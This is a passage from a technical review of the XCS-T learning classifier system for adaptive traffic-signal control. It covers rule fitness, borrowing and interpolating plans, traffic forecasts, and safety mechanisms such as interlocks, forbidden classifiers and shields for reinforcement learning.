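accuracy = 1 if ε is below 2 seconds, and otherwise 0.1 × (ε/2)⁻⁵.

The accuracy drops to 0.1 as soon as the error estimate reaches the tolerance of 2 seconds, and at 4 seconds it is only 0.003. XCS-T then divides each rule's accuracy by the total accuracy of all the rules it is updating. Calling this share r, the fitness update is

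F ← F + β(r − F).

*Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) still uses this accuracy function. It also uses the same form of error update, but with the error of the whole system in place of each rule's own. Most of Prothmann's settings match the usual ones listed in Hansmeier's *XCS for Self-awareness in Autonomous Computing Systems* (2023). The main exceptions are the tolerance of 2 seconds, which suits the scale of traffic delays, and the initial error estimate of 25 seconds, which is normally zero in XCS.

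Fitness in XCS-T depends on a share, so a rule that is the only one proposing its plan always gets r = 1, however wrong its predictions are. Its fitness rises from 0.01 to 0.21 after one use and to 0.68 after five. Fitness therefore reflects accuracy only when several rules propose the same plan. If an original rule and its widened copy have error estimates of 1 second and 4 seconds, their shares are 0.997 and 0.003. When both rules match, the original's prediction soon dominates the average.

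### How long a wrong prediction lasts

Suppose the simulator gives a plan a delay of 20 seconds, but on the street it really causes 30. Another plan for the same traffic has a correct prediction of 25 seconds. XCS-T starts with the worse plan because its prediction is lower. Leaving out random noise, its rule changes as follows:

| Live uses so far | Prediction | Error estimate | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
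| 0 | 20.0 s | 25.0 s | 0.01 |
| 1 | 22.0 s | 22.0 s | 0.21 |
| 2 | 23.6 s | 19.2 s | 0.37 |
| 3 | 24.9 s | 16.6 s | 0.49 |
| 4 | 25.9 s | 14.3 s | 0.59 |

The prediction passes 25 seconds only after the fourth use, and XCS-T then switches to the better plan. By then, at two 70-second cycles per use, the worse plan has run for over nine minutes and delayed each driver by an extra five seconds on average. The error estimate falls throughout, even though the plan performs badly, because it started at 25 seconds and the largest error observed is 10 seconds. The fitness rises for the reason given above, but neither it nor the error estimate affects the choice.

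Smaller mistakes take longer to correct but delay drivers less. If the plan's true delay were 26 seconds, XCS-T would need to use it nine times before switching, and each driver would lose only one second.

Many versions of XCS correct new rules faster. In the common version that Hansmeier describes, a new rule's prediction starts out as the average of its results so far. On the rule's kth use, the prediction moves 1/k of the way towards the new result, until 1/k has fallen to the learning rate. The first measured delay therefore completely replaces the initial value. In the example, the prediction would jump from 20 to 30 seconds after one use, and XCS-T would switch at once.

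Prothmann's equations apply the rate of 0.2 from the first use, so the simulated value still influences the estimate. The thesis doesn't mention early averaging, but it describes the updates as those of XCS, so the program itself may have used it.

Which version works better depends on how accurate the simulator is. Early averaging discards the result of a three-hour simulated test after about two minutes on the street. Suppose the simulator correctly predicts a delay of 24 seconds for one plan and 25 for its rival. With early averaging, a first measurement more than one second too high makes XCS-T drop the better plan. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, this happens about one time in four. With the plain updates, the first measurement would have to be more than five seconds too high, which is very unlikely. Early averaging is the better choice when simulated delays are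 often wrong by much more than the noise in a live measurement.

### How long to wait and how wide to make a condition

XCS-T has two settings that XCS lacks, the waiting period and the width of a new rule's condition. A short waiting period lets the controller react quickly, but each delay measurement covers less traffic. Narrow conditions limit each plan to traffic similar to what it was evolved for, but the controller needs more rules to cover the same range of flows.

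Prothmann tested both settings on the Hamburg intersection from 6 a.m. to noon, when traffic varied considerably. The controller started with no rules, and the search layer used Webster's formula instead of the simulator. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Waiting period | Width per lane | Average delay | Stored rules | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | ±60 vehicles/h | 22.9 s | 121.3 | 70.0 |
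| 2 cycles | ±60 vehicles/h | 23.0 s | 93.5 | 53.0 |
| 3 cycles | ±60 vehicles/h | 23.8 s | 79.3 | 43.6 |
| 2 cycles | ±40 vehicles/h | 22.7 s | 158.1 | 85.1 |
| 2 cycles | ±80 vehicles/h | 23.7 s | 61.2 | 36.1 |

There are more rules than searches because widening also adds rules.

Compared with waiting two cycles, waiting one reduced delay by only 0.1 seconds and required 32% more searches, while waiting three increased delay by 0.8 seconds. The noisier measurements with a one-cycle wait evidently did little harm. XCS-T mostly changes plans when the flows change, and it measures flows over the last ten cycles whatever the waiting period. On average it changed the plan every 3.3, 6 and 7.2 minutes with waits of one, two and three cycles, respectively. With all three waits, it chose longer cycles in heavy traffic, where they waste less time on changeovers, and shorter ones in light traffic.

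Narrowing the conditions from a width of 60 vehicles per hour to 40 saved 0.3 seconds but required about 60% more searches. Widening them to 80 added 0.7 seconds. Prothmann therefore recommends two cycles and a width of 60 vehicles per hour. Prothmann treated the two settings as independent, so combinations such as one cycle with a width of 80 remain untested.

The number of searches matters more when the search layer uses the simulator, because a full simulated search takes seven to ten minutes. Even the recommended width, with 53 searches over six hours, or about one every seven minutes, would keep the search layer busy all morning. The narrower width, with 85 searches, or about one every four minutes, would create a growing backlog.

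Webster's formula helps explain why wide conditions perform worse. In the lane with 30 seconds of green, a rule created at 600 vehicles an hour has a predicted delay of 22.8 seconds. The delay ranges from 20.5 to 26.2 seconds across a condition with a width of 40, from 19.6 to 28.7 seconds with a width of 60, and from 18.8 to 32.2 seconds with a width of 80. A single prediction can't be right over such a range, even if the simulator is perfect and the measurements contain no noise. Wider conditions also overlap more, so XCS-T more often compares predictions made for different amounts of traffic.

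The test figures also show that little live correction takes place in the first few hours. With a two-cycle wait, XCS-T makes a decision about every 2.4 minutes, or 150 times in six hours, which averages fewer than three uses for each of the 53 evolved plans. Some plans will have run much more often than others, but a typical one didn't reach the four uses needed in the example above. During the first morning, the controller's choices therefore depend mainly on the delays that the search layer supplied.

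### Deleting rules

The live layer in these tests could store up to 200 rules. When a new rule takes the population over its limit, XCS-T deletes a rule chosen by a weighted random draw, as in XCS.

According to Hansmeier, a rule's weight is the average number of rules that the system updates together with it. If the rule has had more than 20 uses and its fitness is below a tenth of the population's average, the system multiplies this weight by the average fitness divided by the rule's own. In XCS, this weighting thins out areas with many similar rules and removes rules that predict badly.

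In XCS-T, most rules share their plan with no other rule, so the system updates them alone and they all have a weight of about 1. The system is then just as likely to delete a rule that has worked well for weeks as one that has never been used. The weights differ mainly among rules that share a plan. Suppose an original and two widened copies are always updated together, and the average fitness in the population is 0.5. If one of the copies has a fitness of 0.02, its weight rises from 3 to 75 (3 × 25), but only after more than 20 uses. The higher weight fits Prothmann's aim of removing widened rules with poor predictions. Deletion had little influence on the tests above, where the average number of rules stayed below 200.

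### What XCS-T leaves out

XCS-T drops breeding, exploration steps and covering with random actions, the three ways in which XCS experiments in its environment. According to Hansmeier, the common version of XCS creates new rules until the match set contains every possible action. XCS-T needs only one matching rule. With thousands of signal plans, the common version would create thousands of untested rules for a single traffic situation.

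XCS-T also omits subsumption, a step in which XCS deletes a specific rule if a more general and sufficiently accurate one proposes the same action. Prothmann reasons that subsumption would remove few rules because the plans differ so much, and that the specific rules are useful to fall back on if conditions change.

The live layer still learns how much delay each plan causes in the traffic its rules cover, and which of several matching plans is best. But it no longer learns how broad a rule's condition should be. In XCS, broad rules match more often and so get more chances to reproduce, while rules that are too broad predict badly and lose fitness. Hansmeier explains that these two pressures together favour the broadest rules that still predict accurately.

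XCS-T instead gives every new rule the same width per lane. Webster's formula suggests that this is too rigid for the lane with 30 seconds of green. Around 300 vehicles an hour, the delay rises only from 12.8 to 14.7 seconds across a range of ±60 vehicles. Around 600, it changes by nine seconds across the same range. A system that learned its own widths could use broad conditions in light traffic and save searches for heavy traffic, where small differences matter.

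In another thesis from Schmeck's group in Karlsruhe, *Heuristic-based Genetic Operation in Classifier Systems*, Fredivianus (2015) keeps this kind of learning but tries to make it faster. Fredivianus attributes much of XCS's slowness to the random way it generalises its rules. The proposed system, XCS-RC, replaces mutation and recombination with rule combining, which forms a broader rule that covers two existing ones. If no stored rule contradicts the broader rule, it replaces the narrower rules it covers. The broader rule can still be wrong if the system has seen too few cases, so XCS-RC also tries out rules with little experience and removes generalisations that later results disprove.

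Fredivianus reports that XCS-RC learned faster than XCS and needed fewer rules on standard test problems. In one task, only six of the 18 input bits determined the correct output bit. An extended version of XCS-RC that filtered out irrelevant inputs and unreliable rules was over 95% correct after 1,200 trials, with fewer than 30 rules.

That is fast for a classifier system but still slow for an intersection. At one decision every 2.4 minutes, 1,200 trials would take two days, and this problem had two possible actions instead of thousands. XCS-RC also alternated between exploration and exploitation in these tests. It reduces the number of trials a learner needs, but the trials still take place in the live system.

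## What happens when no tested rule fits

When no tested rule matches the current traffic, XCS-T uses a stored plan while the search layer develops a new one. Prothmann reasons that a plan evolved for similar traffic is most likely to work.

### Borrowing a plan

XCS-T measures the Euclidean distance between the current flows and the flows for which the search layer created each rule. It then copies the nearest rule and widens the copy to include the current flows. If the range for a signal group runs from l to u and the current flow is M, the copy's range runs from min(l, M) to max(u, M).

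For the capacity check, XCS-T uses the plan's green times to calculate how many vehicles an hour each signal group can let through. If the signal adjusts its green times to traffic, XCS-T uses the longest possible ones. If the current flow in any group exceeds the group's capacity, XCS-T discards the copy and tries the next nearest rule. If every rule fails, it runs a default plan.

Suppose an intersection has two single-lane signal groups, A and B, and needs 10 seconds per cycle for changeovers. XCS-T has two rules:

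| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Created for flows of (A, B) | 600, 300 | 400, 700 |
| Range for A | 540–660 | 340–460 |
| Range for B | 240–360 | 640–760 |
| Cycle | 50 s | 70 s |
| Green time (A, B) | 27 s, 13 s | 22 s, 38 s |
| Capacity (A, B) | 972, 468 | 566, 977 |

The detectors now report 500 vehicles an hour in A and 480 in B, which neither rule matches. Rule 1 is nearer, at a distance of 206 against 242 for rule 2. But rule 1's plan lets only 468 vehicles an hour through in B, so the queue there would keep growing. XCS-T discards the copy of rule 1 and copies rule 2, whose plan has room for both flows. The new copy gets a range of 340–500 for A and 480–760 for B, and its plan takes effect.

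Webster's formula gives an average delay of 26.8 seconds for this plan in the current traffic, compared with 15.9 seconds for a 50-second cycle with 20 seconds of green for each group. Borrowing the plan therefore adds about 11 seconds to the average delay until the search finds a better one.

The capacity check prevents steady overload but not long delays. If A's flow were 560 instead of 500, the borrowed plan would still pass, with A at 99% of its capacity. Webster's formula gives A a delay of about five minutes. The formula overestimates delay this close to capacity, but the queue would certainly be long. The distance measure has a related weakness, because it gives a difference of 50 vehicles an hour the same weight in a nearly full lane as in a nearly empty one.

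### An action tested for different traffic

XCS-T can therefore run a plan that was not tested for the current traffic. The search layer tested the borrowed plan for different traffic, and the default plan may not have been designed for the current traffic either. XCS-T never runs a random plan, however, and every borrowed plan can handle the measured flows, provided the capacity calculation is right. Prothmann acknowledges that widened rules can cause longer delays than necessary and that their predictions become less accurate the further XCS-T widens them. XCS-T detects these problems only after running the plan on the street.

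Widened rules are also common. If each search in the six-hour tests added one rule, about 40 of the 93.5 rules stored with the recommended settings were widened copies.

These copies remain after the search ends. In the example, the original condition of rule 2 covers 120 × 120 combinations of flows, while the copy's condition covers 160 × 280, about three times as many. With ten signal groups, widening every range by a fifth makes the condition six times as large. The capacity check still holds throughout the widened condition, because no upper limit exceeds the plan's capacity. But XCS-T requests a search only when no rule matches, so a widened copy can prevent searches for traffic that nobody has simulated.

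The copy also inherits the original rule's prediction, which is too low if traffic is now heavier. Suppose the search layer created a plan with a 50-second cycle and equal greens for 400 vehicles an hour in each group, with a predicted delay of 13.2 seconds. At 660 vehicles an hour in each group, the delay calculated from the formula is 37.5 seconds, compared with 28.6 seconds for a plan with an 80-second cycle. When the search layer delivers the better plan, XCS-T may still choose the widened copy because its predicted delay is lower. With the update rule described earlier, the copy's prediction passes 28.6 seconds after five uses. Five uses take a little over eight minutes, about as long as the search, so live results will usually have corrected an error this large by the time the new rule arrives.

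### When borrowing is reasonable

Borrowing works if similar situations need similar actions. In *Restricted on-line learning in real-world systems*, Tomforde, Brameshuber and colleagues (2011) asked which technical systems suit the layered scheme, using mathematical functions as stand-ins for real systems. They found that the scheme works well, even with noise, where the good settings are "steadily representable by functions of the situation space". "Steadily" probably translates the German *stetig*, the mathematical term for "continuous". A continuous function has no jumps, so a small enough change in the situation changes the best setting only slightly.

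Traffic signals mostly fit this description. For the flows of 500 and 480 in the example, an even split of the green time is close to ideal for a 50-second cycle. Moving two seconds of green from B to A adds 0.5 seconds to the average delay, and moving four seconds adds 3.5. Moving seven seconds gives rule 1's plan, which overloads B. A slightly wrong plan is nearly as good as the right one, but delay rises steeply as a group approaches its capacity.

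Borrowing the nearest rule can fail. Suppose a web server with 16 gigabytes of memory can send out a full version of a site, which takes 10 megabytes per visitor, or a light version, which takes 2. One rule, created for 1,550 simultaneous visitors, correctly chooses the full version, which needs 15.5 gigabytes. Another, created for 1,800 visitors, chooses the light one. When 1,650 visitors arrive, the nearest rule is the one for 1,550. Although there are only 6% more visitors than that rule was created for, the full version now needs 16.5 gigabytes, so the server starts moving data to disk and every page loads very slowly.

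The server fails because the result of the old action suddenly gets much worse, not simply because another action becomes the best one. If the results of two actions both change gradually, they are equal at the point where one overtakes the other, so using the old action slightly too long does little harm. A check on memory would have prevented the failure, just as XCS-T's capacity check rejects plans that would overload a lane. Such a check only works for a danger that the designer knew about and could calculate. The study by Tomforde and colleagues describes the kind of system that suits the scheme, but someone still has to find out whether a particular system fits that description.

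### Interpolating between known rules

XCS-T borrows from one rule even when several others are almost as close. Interpolation combines several neighbours, giving the closest the most weight. Stein, Eymüller and colleagues (2016), in *Interpolation-based Classifier Generation in XCSF*, tried this in XCSF, a version of XCS that learns to approximate a mathematical function. Each XCSF rule covers one region and contains a linear formula for the function's value there. When no rule matches, XCSF normally creates one whose formula has random coefficients. Stein and colleagues instead calculated the starting coefficients from neighbouring rules, giving a rule at distance d the weight

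w = ((R − d) / (R × d))²,

where R is the radius beyond which rules no longer count. Each starting value is the weighted average of the neighbours' values.

Stein and colleagues ran each test 30 times, with 200,000 trials per run. Interpolating the starting values reduced the average error by 19% on a smooth six-dimensional surface. It reduced the error by 13% on a curved function of three variables, but by only 1% on the six-variable version of that function. On a function with many steep hills and valleys, the reduction was 6%. The improvement came mainly at the beginning, when XCSF was still creating many rules. They conclude that interpolation helps more when ordinary XCSF can already approximate the function well.

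In the signal-plan example, the same weighting method with a radius of 400 vehicles an hour gives rule 1 a weight of 67% and rule 2 a weight of 33%. The averaged plan has a cycle of 56.5 seconds, with 25.4 seconds of green for A and 21.1 for B. It passes the capacity check, and Webster's formula gives it a delay of 16.7 seconds, compared with 26.8 for the borrowed plan and 15.9 for the even split. The example favours averaging because the current traffic lies between the two known situations. The averaged plan is a new action that no simulator has tested for any traffic, so using it immediately would depart further from the scheme's principle than widening does. A quick calculation with Webster's formula could screen it first.

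Interpolating the predictions instead would give XCS-T an estimate that is much too low for the borrowed plan. By the formula, the two rules have delays of 13.5 and 19.0 seconds in the traffic they were made for, and the weighted average is 15.3 seconds. That is a good estimate for a plan designed for the current traffic, which the borrowed plan was not. XCSF avoids this problem because it has only one action, so all its rules predict the same quantity.

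Stein, Tomforde and colleagues (2016) addressed this problem for traffic signals in *Dealing with Unforeseen Situations in the Context of Self-Adaptive Urban Traffic Control*. In the Augsburg doctoral thesis *Interpolation-Assisted Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning*, Stein (2019) also took the parts of the interpolation work that suited signal control and applied them to a realistic traffic scenario.

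### Using forecasts to start earlier

If the controller could forecast traffic, the search layer could have a rule ready in time. In *Concepts for Resilient Traffic Management based on Organic Computing*, Sommer and Tomforde (2016) argue that forecasts matter more when a system has fewer opportunities to adapt. They call a system resilient if it predicts and prevents problems rather than merely recovering from them.

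In *Anticipatory Adaptation of Signalisation Based on Traffic Flow Forecasts*, Sommer and Hähner (2016) built forecasts into the traffic controller. Four statistical methods each predict the flow of every turning movement three minutes ahead, and the controller averages their results. It then combines this forecast with the current measurement, giving the forecast more weight when recent forecasts were more accurate. The accuracy measure, the mean absolute scaled error, compares the forecast errors with those of repeating the last value. At an error of 0, the controller uses only the forecast. At 0.6 it gives the forecast and the measurement equal weight, and above 1.2 it ignores the forecast.

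Sommer and Hähner simulated a Hamburg intersection from 5:30 a.m. to 12:30 p.m., using traffic counts from a Tuesday in May 2004. The controller started with only the engineers' fixed-time plan. The results are averages over three runs:

| | Fixed-time plan | Organic controller | Organic controller with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay per km | 171.7 s | 156.3 s | 151.0 s |
| Average stop time per km | 152.4 s | 137.0 s | 131.6 s |
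| Average number of queuing vehicles | 52.4 | 46.4 | 43.9 |

The organic controller had already reduced the delay by 9%, and forecasts reduced it by a further 3.4%. Three runs are few for a difference this small, and the comparison does not show whether the controller had suitable rules ready more often. The improvement may come just from changing plans sooner, since the ordinary controller uses flows averaged over the last ten cycles.

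A three-minute forecast is also too short for a simulated search that takes seven to ten minutes. Sommer and Tomforde cite a study of traffic in Duisburg that found simple forecasts usable up to about 15 minutes ahead, which would leave just enough time for the search. Forecasts based on past days can reach further, but they work best on ordinary days, when the controller is least likely to lack a rule.

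### Choosing what to simulate next

The search layer could also use idle time to create rules for traffic conditions that are neither present nor forecast. In *A concept for proactive knowledge construction in self-learning autonomous systems* (2019), Stein, Tomforde and colleagues propose that a system should look for regions its rules cover poorly, which they call knowledge gaps, and fill them in advance.

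The controller cannot create a rule for every combination of traffic flows. If each flow can range from 0 to 800 vehicles an hour and each rule covers a range of 120, one signal group needs seven rules. Covering every combination for ten groups then takes 7¹⁰ rules, or about 282 million. At eight minutes per search, creating them all would take about 4,300 years. In eight quiet hours at night, the controller could run 60 searches, slightly more than it needed in its six-hour morning test. Whether those searches help depends on which 60 combinations it chooses.

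Active learning is a family of methods for making such choices. It was developed for problems in which training examples are expensive to label, often because a human expert must do it, so the program selects the examples it would learn the most from. In the layered scheme, the simulator would supply the labels instead. Reichhuber and Tomforde explain that the program can choose examples from a pool of recorded cases or generate new ones. A simulator allows either, since it can run any traffic the search layer specifies.

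A common strategy is to pick the cases the program is least certain about. Reichhuber and Tomforde suggest estimating uncertainty from how often a system has used the rules in each region and how accurate those rules' predictions have been. They also want the system to predict which situations are likely to come next and check whether it has suitable rules for them. Uncertainty alone would be a poor guide for an intersection, because most combinations of traffic flows never occur there. Another strategy therefore multiplies a case's uncertainty by how common similar cases are.

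At an intersection, the search layer could apply this idea by multiplying the frequency of a situation by the extra delay that borrowing would cause. Traffic that occurs 2% of the time and would be delayed by three extra seconds would score 0.06. Traffic that occurs 0.1% of the time and would be delayed by 20 extra seconds would score 0.02, so the search layer would work on it later. This is a sensible way to reduce average delay, but it gives low priority to days like the World Cup match, which the scheme was meant to handle. The system therefore still needs the immediate fallback, however well the overnight search works.

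Proactive rule construction is still largely a proposal. Reichhuber and Tomforde's article is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Earlier, Stein, Maier and Hähner (2017) combined XCS with ideas from active learning in *Toward curious learning classifier systems*. Stein's thesis later outlined a formal proof that building rules in advance is beneficial, and a first method for doing so.

Recent work from the two groups has mostly been on other topics. *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)* (Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 papers. In Augsburg, Heider has worked on learning compact sets of rules from fixed data. In Kiel, Schönberner and Tomforde have studied XCSF on tasks that require a series of decisions. They found that when each rule contained a small neural network instead of a linear formula, XCSF did as well or better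 without evolutionary breeding than with it. It used on average fewer than 60 rules, which it had created at random when no existing rule matched. More flexible rules might let a system cover unfamiliar situations with fewer rules, though these tests allowed free exploration, which XCS-T does not.

Of the work in the review, Orhand and Ayadi's comes closest to directed and cautious exploration. They used a related classifier system to find paths through mazes, and added an ontology, a formal description of the objects in the maze and how they relate to one another. In their two examples, the ontology steers exploration towards places where the system has little experience and rejects dangerous actions before the system tries them.

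## Which limits hold whatever the learner does

A traffic signal plan can break a hard constraint, for example by giving green to two streams that cross, or it can respect every constraint and still make drivers wait for minutes. "Safe" can mean avoiding either problem. Here, constraint safety means that no action breaks a hard constraint, and acceptable performance means that actions work tolerably well.

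The literature often does not distinguish the two. Hansmeier, for example, says that the simulator in the layered scheme detects rules that violate safety requirements, so that the system can discard them. But the search layer of the Karlsruhe traffic controller scores plans only by their average delay, and a search for low delay would favour dangerous plans if it could create them. Suppose two crossing lanes carry 500 and 480 vehicles an hour. If both had green all the time, Webster's formula would give an average delay of about a third of a second, compared with 15.9 seconds for a legal plan that shares the green evenly.

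### Hard limits in the traffic system

The first safeguards at the intersection are interlocks, safety mechanisms in the device that switches the lights. They keep working when the learner changes the timings. The learner is an add-on, so the signal can also run without it.

An engineer decides what the learner may change and sets the limits. These include minimum green times, which phases may follow one another, and the clearance time, a pause that lets vehicles leave the intersection before crossing traffic gets green. The search layer encodes each plan in a way that fixes the order of the phases and keeps the plan within these limits.

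If the learner could also create new phase orders, the engineer would have to supply a table of clearance times, and the system would have to check that every signal group gets green at least once per cycle. The design rules out evolving the control logic itself at a working signal, because safety concerns probably make that infeasible.

These limits hold whether a plan is random, borrowed or badly mispredicted by the simulator, but they depend on the engineer's figures. If trucks need six seconds to clear the intersection and the engineer enters four, the system will accept dangerous plans.

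### What a simulated test can establish

Simulation can estimate whether performance will be acceptable, but it doesn't prove a bound. A plan with an average delay of 21 seconds in an accurate simulator will usually do about as well in similar traffic, but the delay could still be much longer when an unusual number of cars arrive at once.

Tests are even weaker evidence that something never happens. Suppose a faulty control program gives green to two crossing streams once in a thousand cycles, at random. The longest tests in the search layer last 10,800 simulated seconds, or 154 cycles of 70 seconds. Such a test would miss the fault 86% of the time, even if the simulator reported every conflict. On the street, the signal runs 1,234 cycles a day, so the fault would occur more than once a day on average.

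### Rules that forbid an action

In the traffic system, the hard limits lie outside the live layer's rules. Hansmeier and Platzner (2022), in *Integrating Safety Guarantees into the Learning Classifier System XCS*, put such limits into the rule population. They add hand-written rules, called forbidden classifiers, that ban an action in certain situations. A forbidden classifier has a condition and an action but needs no prediction, because XCS never carries out its action.

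When a forbidden rule matches, XCS removes its action from the candidates, no matter how many ordinary rules propose it or how good their predictions are. If too few actions remain, covering adds rules for other permitted actions. XCS then explores or exploits as usual among the remaining actions.

The method also changes how XCS creates and deletes rules. Forbidden rules take no part in breeding, and XCS never deletes them. XCS discards a newly bred rule if a single forbidden rule covers every case in which the new rule could apply. To save computing time, it does not check whether several forbidden rules together cover a new rule. A new rule covered in this way does no harm, since XCS can never choose its action, but it takes up space in the population until XCS deletes it.

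The designer has to know beforehand which actions are harmful in which situations, and must permit at least one action in every situation.

Hansmeier first tested the method on the six-bit multiplexer, a standard problem in which the first two bits specify which of the other four is the correct answer. Two forbidden rules each banned the wrong answer for an eighth of all inputs. Because there are only two possible answers, the bans solved a quarter of the problem in advance, and XCS with these rules started about 12.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary XCS. By the end of the 10,000 trials, ordinary XCS had caught up and both versions were reliably perfect.

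The forbidden rules also changed what XCS learned. One common rule output 0 whenever the second bit was 0. On its own, this rule would be wrong half the time, but the forbidden rules blocked it in exactly those cases, so its predictions were always correct. This let XCS solve the problem with fewer and broader rules. Because these rules depend on the bans, a designer who later lifts a ban cannot assume that they are still correct.

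In the main experiments, a simulated robot searched three mazes for food. Eight forbidden rules, one for each direction, banned moving into a rock. For comparison, Hansmeier used an external monitor that blocked the same moves, gave XCS the worst possible reward for choosing one, and made it choose again. The computing times are averages over 100 trials.

| | Woods1 | Maze4 | Woods14 |
|---|---|---|---|
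| Average shortest path | 1.7 steps | 3.5 steps | 9.5 steps |
| Share of situation–action pairs banned | 21% | 45% | 76% |
| Computing time with monitor | 0.156 s | 1.15 s | 10.67 s |
| Computing time with forbidden rules | 0.126 s | 0.67 s | 4.15 s |
| Smallest sufficient population limit with monitor | 300 | 650 | 1,750 |
| Smallest sufficient population limit with forbidden rules | 250 | 400 | 250 |

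Both methods kept the robot from hitting rocks, so they differed only in how quickly and reliably they learned. In Woods1 and Maze4, both learned the shortest paths about equally fast. In Woods14, XCS with forbidden rules learned them much sooner and more reliably.

The comparison somewhat favours forbidden rules. For the timing tests, Hansmeier set the population limit to the smallest value at which the monitored version could still solve each maze, so that version had no spare capacity. In Woods14, blocked attempts also counted towards the limit of 100 steps per run. The saving still makes sense, because XCS with a monitor has to learn the bans by having its attempts blocked.

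Forbidden rules do not ensure acceptable performance. In half of the runs, the robot explored by choosing at random among the permitted moves. It hit nothing, but it could wander for a long time before finding the food.

The method also suits systems with few actions, such as eight directions. Banning a single signal plan would achieve almost nothing, because a plan with one phase a tenth of a second longer would still be available. The designer would have to ban whole ranges, such as all plans with less than eight seconds of green for B. The traffic system's coding of plans already does this.

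Orhand and Ayadi (2025), in *Towards a neurosymbolic approach based on Anticipatory Learning Classifier Systems and Ontologies*, keep the bans outside the learner, in an ontology that can reject an action or suggest a different one. In their maze, one cell is dangerous, but neither the agent's perceptions nor its rewards indicate this, so the agent cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error. Similarly, a search that measures only delay cannot learn to avoid collisions. They have not yet built or tested the connection between learner and ontology, and they warn that the agent could get stuck if the ontology rejects every action.

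### Computing the bans from a model

Rules that forbid actions are easy to write when the harm is immediate, as when a robot hits a rock. When the harm comes several steps later, the designer has to work out which earlier actions to ban. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. With the valve open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, while 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

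The controller must never open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. If it opens the valve at 94 litres, and 2 litres a second flow in while nothing flows out, the tank is full three seconds later, before the valve is allowed to close. From 93 litres, the level reaches only 99.

A shield is a program that enforces such bans. Its designer can have the bans computed automatically from a formal requirement, such as "the tank never overflows", and a coarse model of everything the environment might do. The model does not have to include probabilities and can leave out whatever does not affect the requirement, such as the tank's heating costs, which the learner has to discover.

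The computation treats the environment as an opponent in a game. As the 2025 survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, the computation first marks every state that breaks the requirement. It then marks every state from which the environment could force the system into a marked state, whatever the learner does, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. The shield permits an action only if every possible response by the environment leads to an unmarked state. For the water tank, this game has 602 states.

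If the model covers everything the real environment can do, the system never breaks the requirement, even while the learner is still exploring. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must, given the model. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) formally defines such a minimal shield and shows that the standard construction produces one.

A shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace a banned action after the learner has chosen it. If it replaces actions, the learner may keep choosing banned ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

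Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, had introduced shields for hardware, using a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. They set three requirements:

- The two roads never have green together.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

A few logic gates can enforce the first two. If h and f mean that the controller requests green for the highway and the farm road, and p means that an emergency vehicle is approaching, the shield sets

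highway green = h and not p

farm road green = f and not h and not p.

If the controller requests green for both roads, the shield gives it only to the highway. To enforce the third requirement, the shield must also store the previous lights. The shield makes the lights meet the requirements whatever the controller's program does, even if that program is too complex to verify. The shield is in effect an interlock that a computer has derived from written requirements.

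A signal that showed red to everyone forever would also meet all three requirements. "Every waiting car eventually gets green" is a liveness property, so no finite stretch of bad behaviour proves a violation. A shield for such a property has no definite point at which to step in, and it may do so too early. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is part of current work on this problem. A deadline avoids the difficulty, because missing it is a definite violation. The traffic system sets one by giving every signal group its minimum green in each cycle and limiting each cycle to 120 seconds.

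### When no absolute guarantee is possible

No shield can guarantee short queues, for example that neither A nor B ever has more than 20 vehicles waiting. In the worst case, a vehicle arrives every two seconds in each lane, or 3,600 an hour in total. With 40 seconds of green to share in a 50-second cycle, the signal lets through at most 1,440 an hour, so no controller can keep the queues within the limit.

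A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the system could still keep the chance of a violation below a threshold over a set number of steps. The calculation assumes that the learner acts as cautiously as possible from then on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a learner may take another permitted risk at every step, so that its total risk exceeds the threshold.

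The survey demonstrates the trade-off with a simulated delivery drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course at each step. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions, but drones with a threshold of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned higher rewards than drones with a threshold of zero or drones with no shield.

Some shields are designed to improve performance rather than enforce safety constraints. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) simulated a crossing where a simple controller gave each direction 20 seconds in turn. Their shield could override the choice of which direction got green. It was designed to keep the longest queues in the two directions equal, with a fixed penalty for each override. Every 500 seconds, the system updated its model from the observed traffic and computed a new shield.

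When 65% of the cars began arriving on one road, the shields cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude. They did so again at six crossings in a model of Helsinki with part of a highway closed. The unshielded controllers were easy to improve on because they did not adapt to the new traffic. When overriding the controller carried a higher penalty, the shield at the single crossing also intervened too little until several updates had improved its model. The shield optimises a long-run average in an estimated model and sets no upper limit on any queue, so its purpose is closer to XCS-T's than to an interlock's.

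### Four bad plans at one intersection

The methods stop different mistakes. Suppose lanes A and B again carry 500 and 480 vehicles an hour, and a learner proposes one of four bad plans:

| Proposed plan | Interlocks and coding | Forbidden rules | Shield with absolute guarantee | Search with simulated delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green for A and B together | Stop it | Stop it if the designer banned it | Stops it if the requirement covers it | May favour it |
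| Green passes from A to B with no clearance time | Stop it | Stop it if the situation includes the previous lights | Stops it if the requirement covers it | May favour it |
| 50-second cycle with 32 s of green for A and 8 s for B | Let it through | Let it through unless the designer banned it for this traffic | Lets it through unless the requirement covers it | Usually rejects it |
| 120-second cycle with 55 s of green for each | Let it through | Let it through | Lets it through | Usually rejects it |

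The plan with eight seconds for B meets a minimum green of eight seconds but lets only 288 vehicles an hour through, so B's queue grows by 192 vehicles an hour. XCS-T's capacity check would also stop this plan if the live layer tried to borrow it. The 120-second plan has enough capacity, but Webster's formula gives it an average delay of about 25 seconds, nine seconds more than the even split in a 50-second cycle. A designer could ban long cycles in light traffic, but the search layer is meant to save designers from having to find every such inefficiency by hand.

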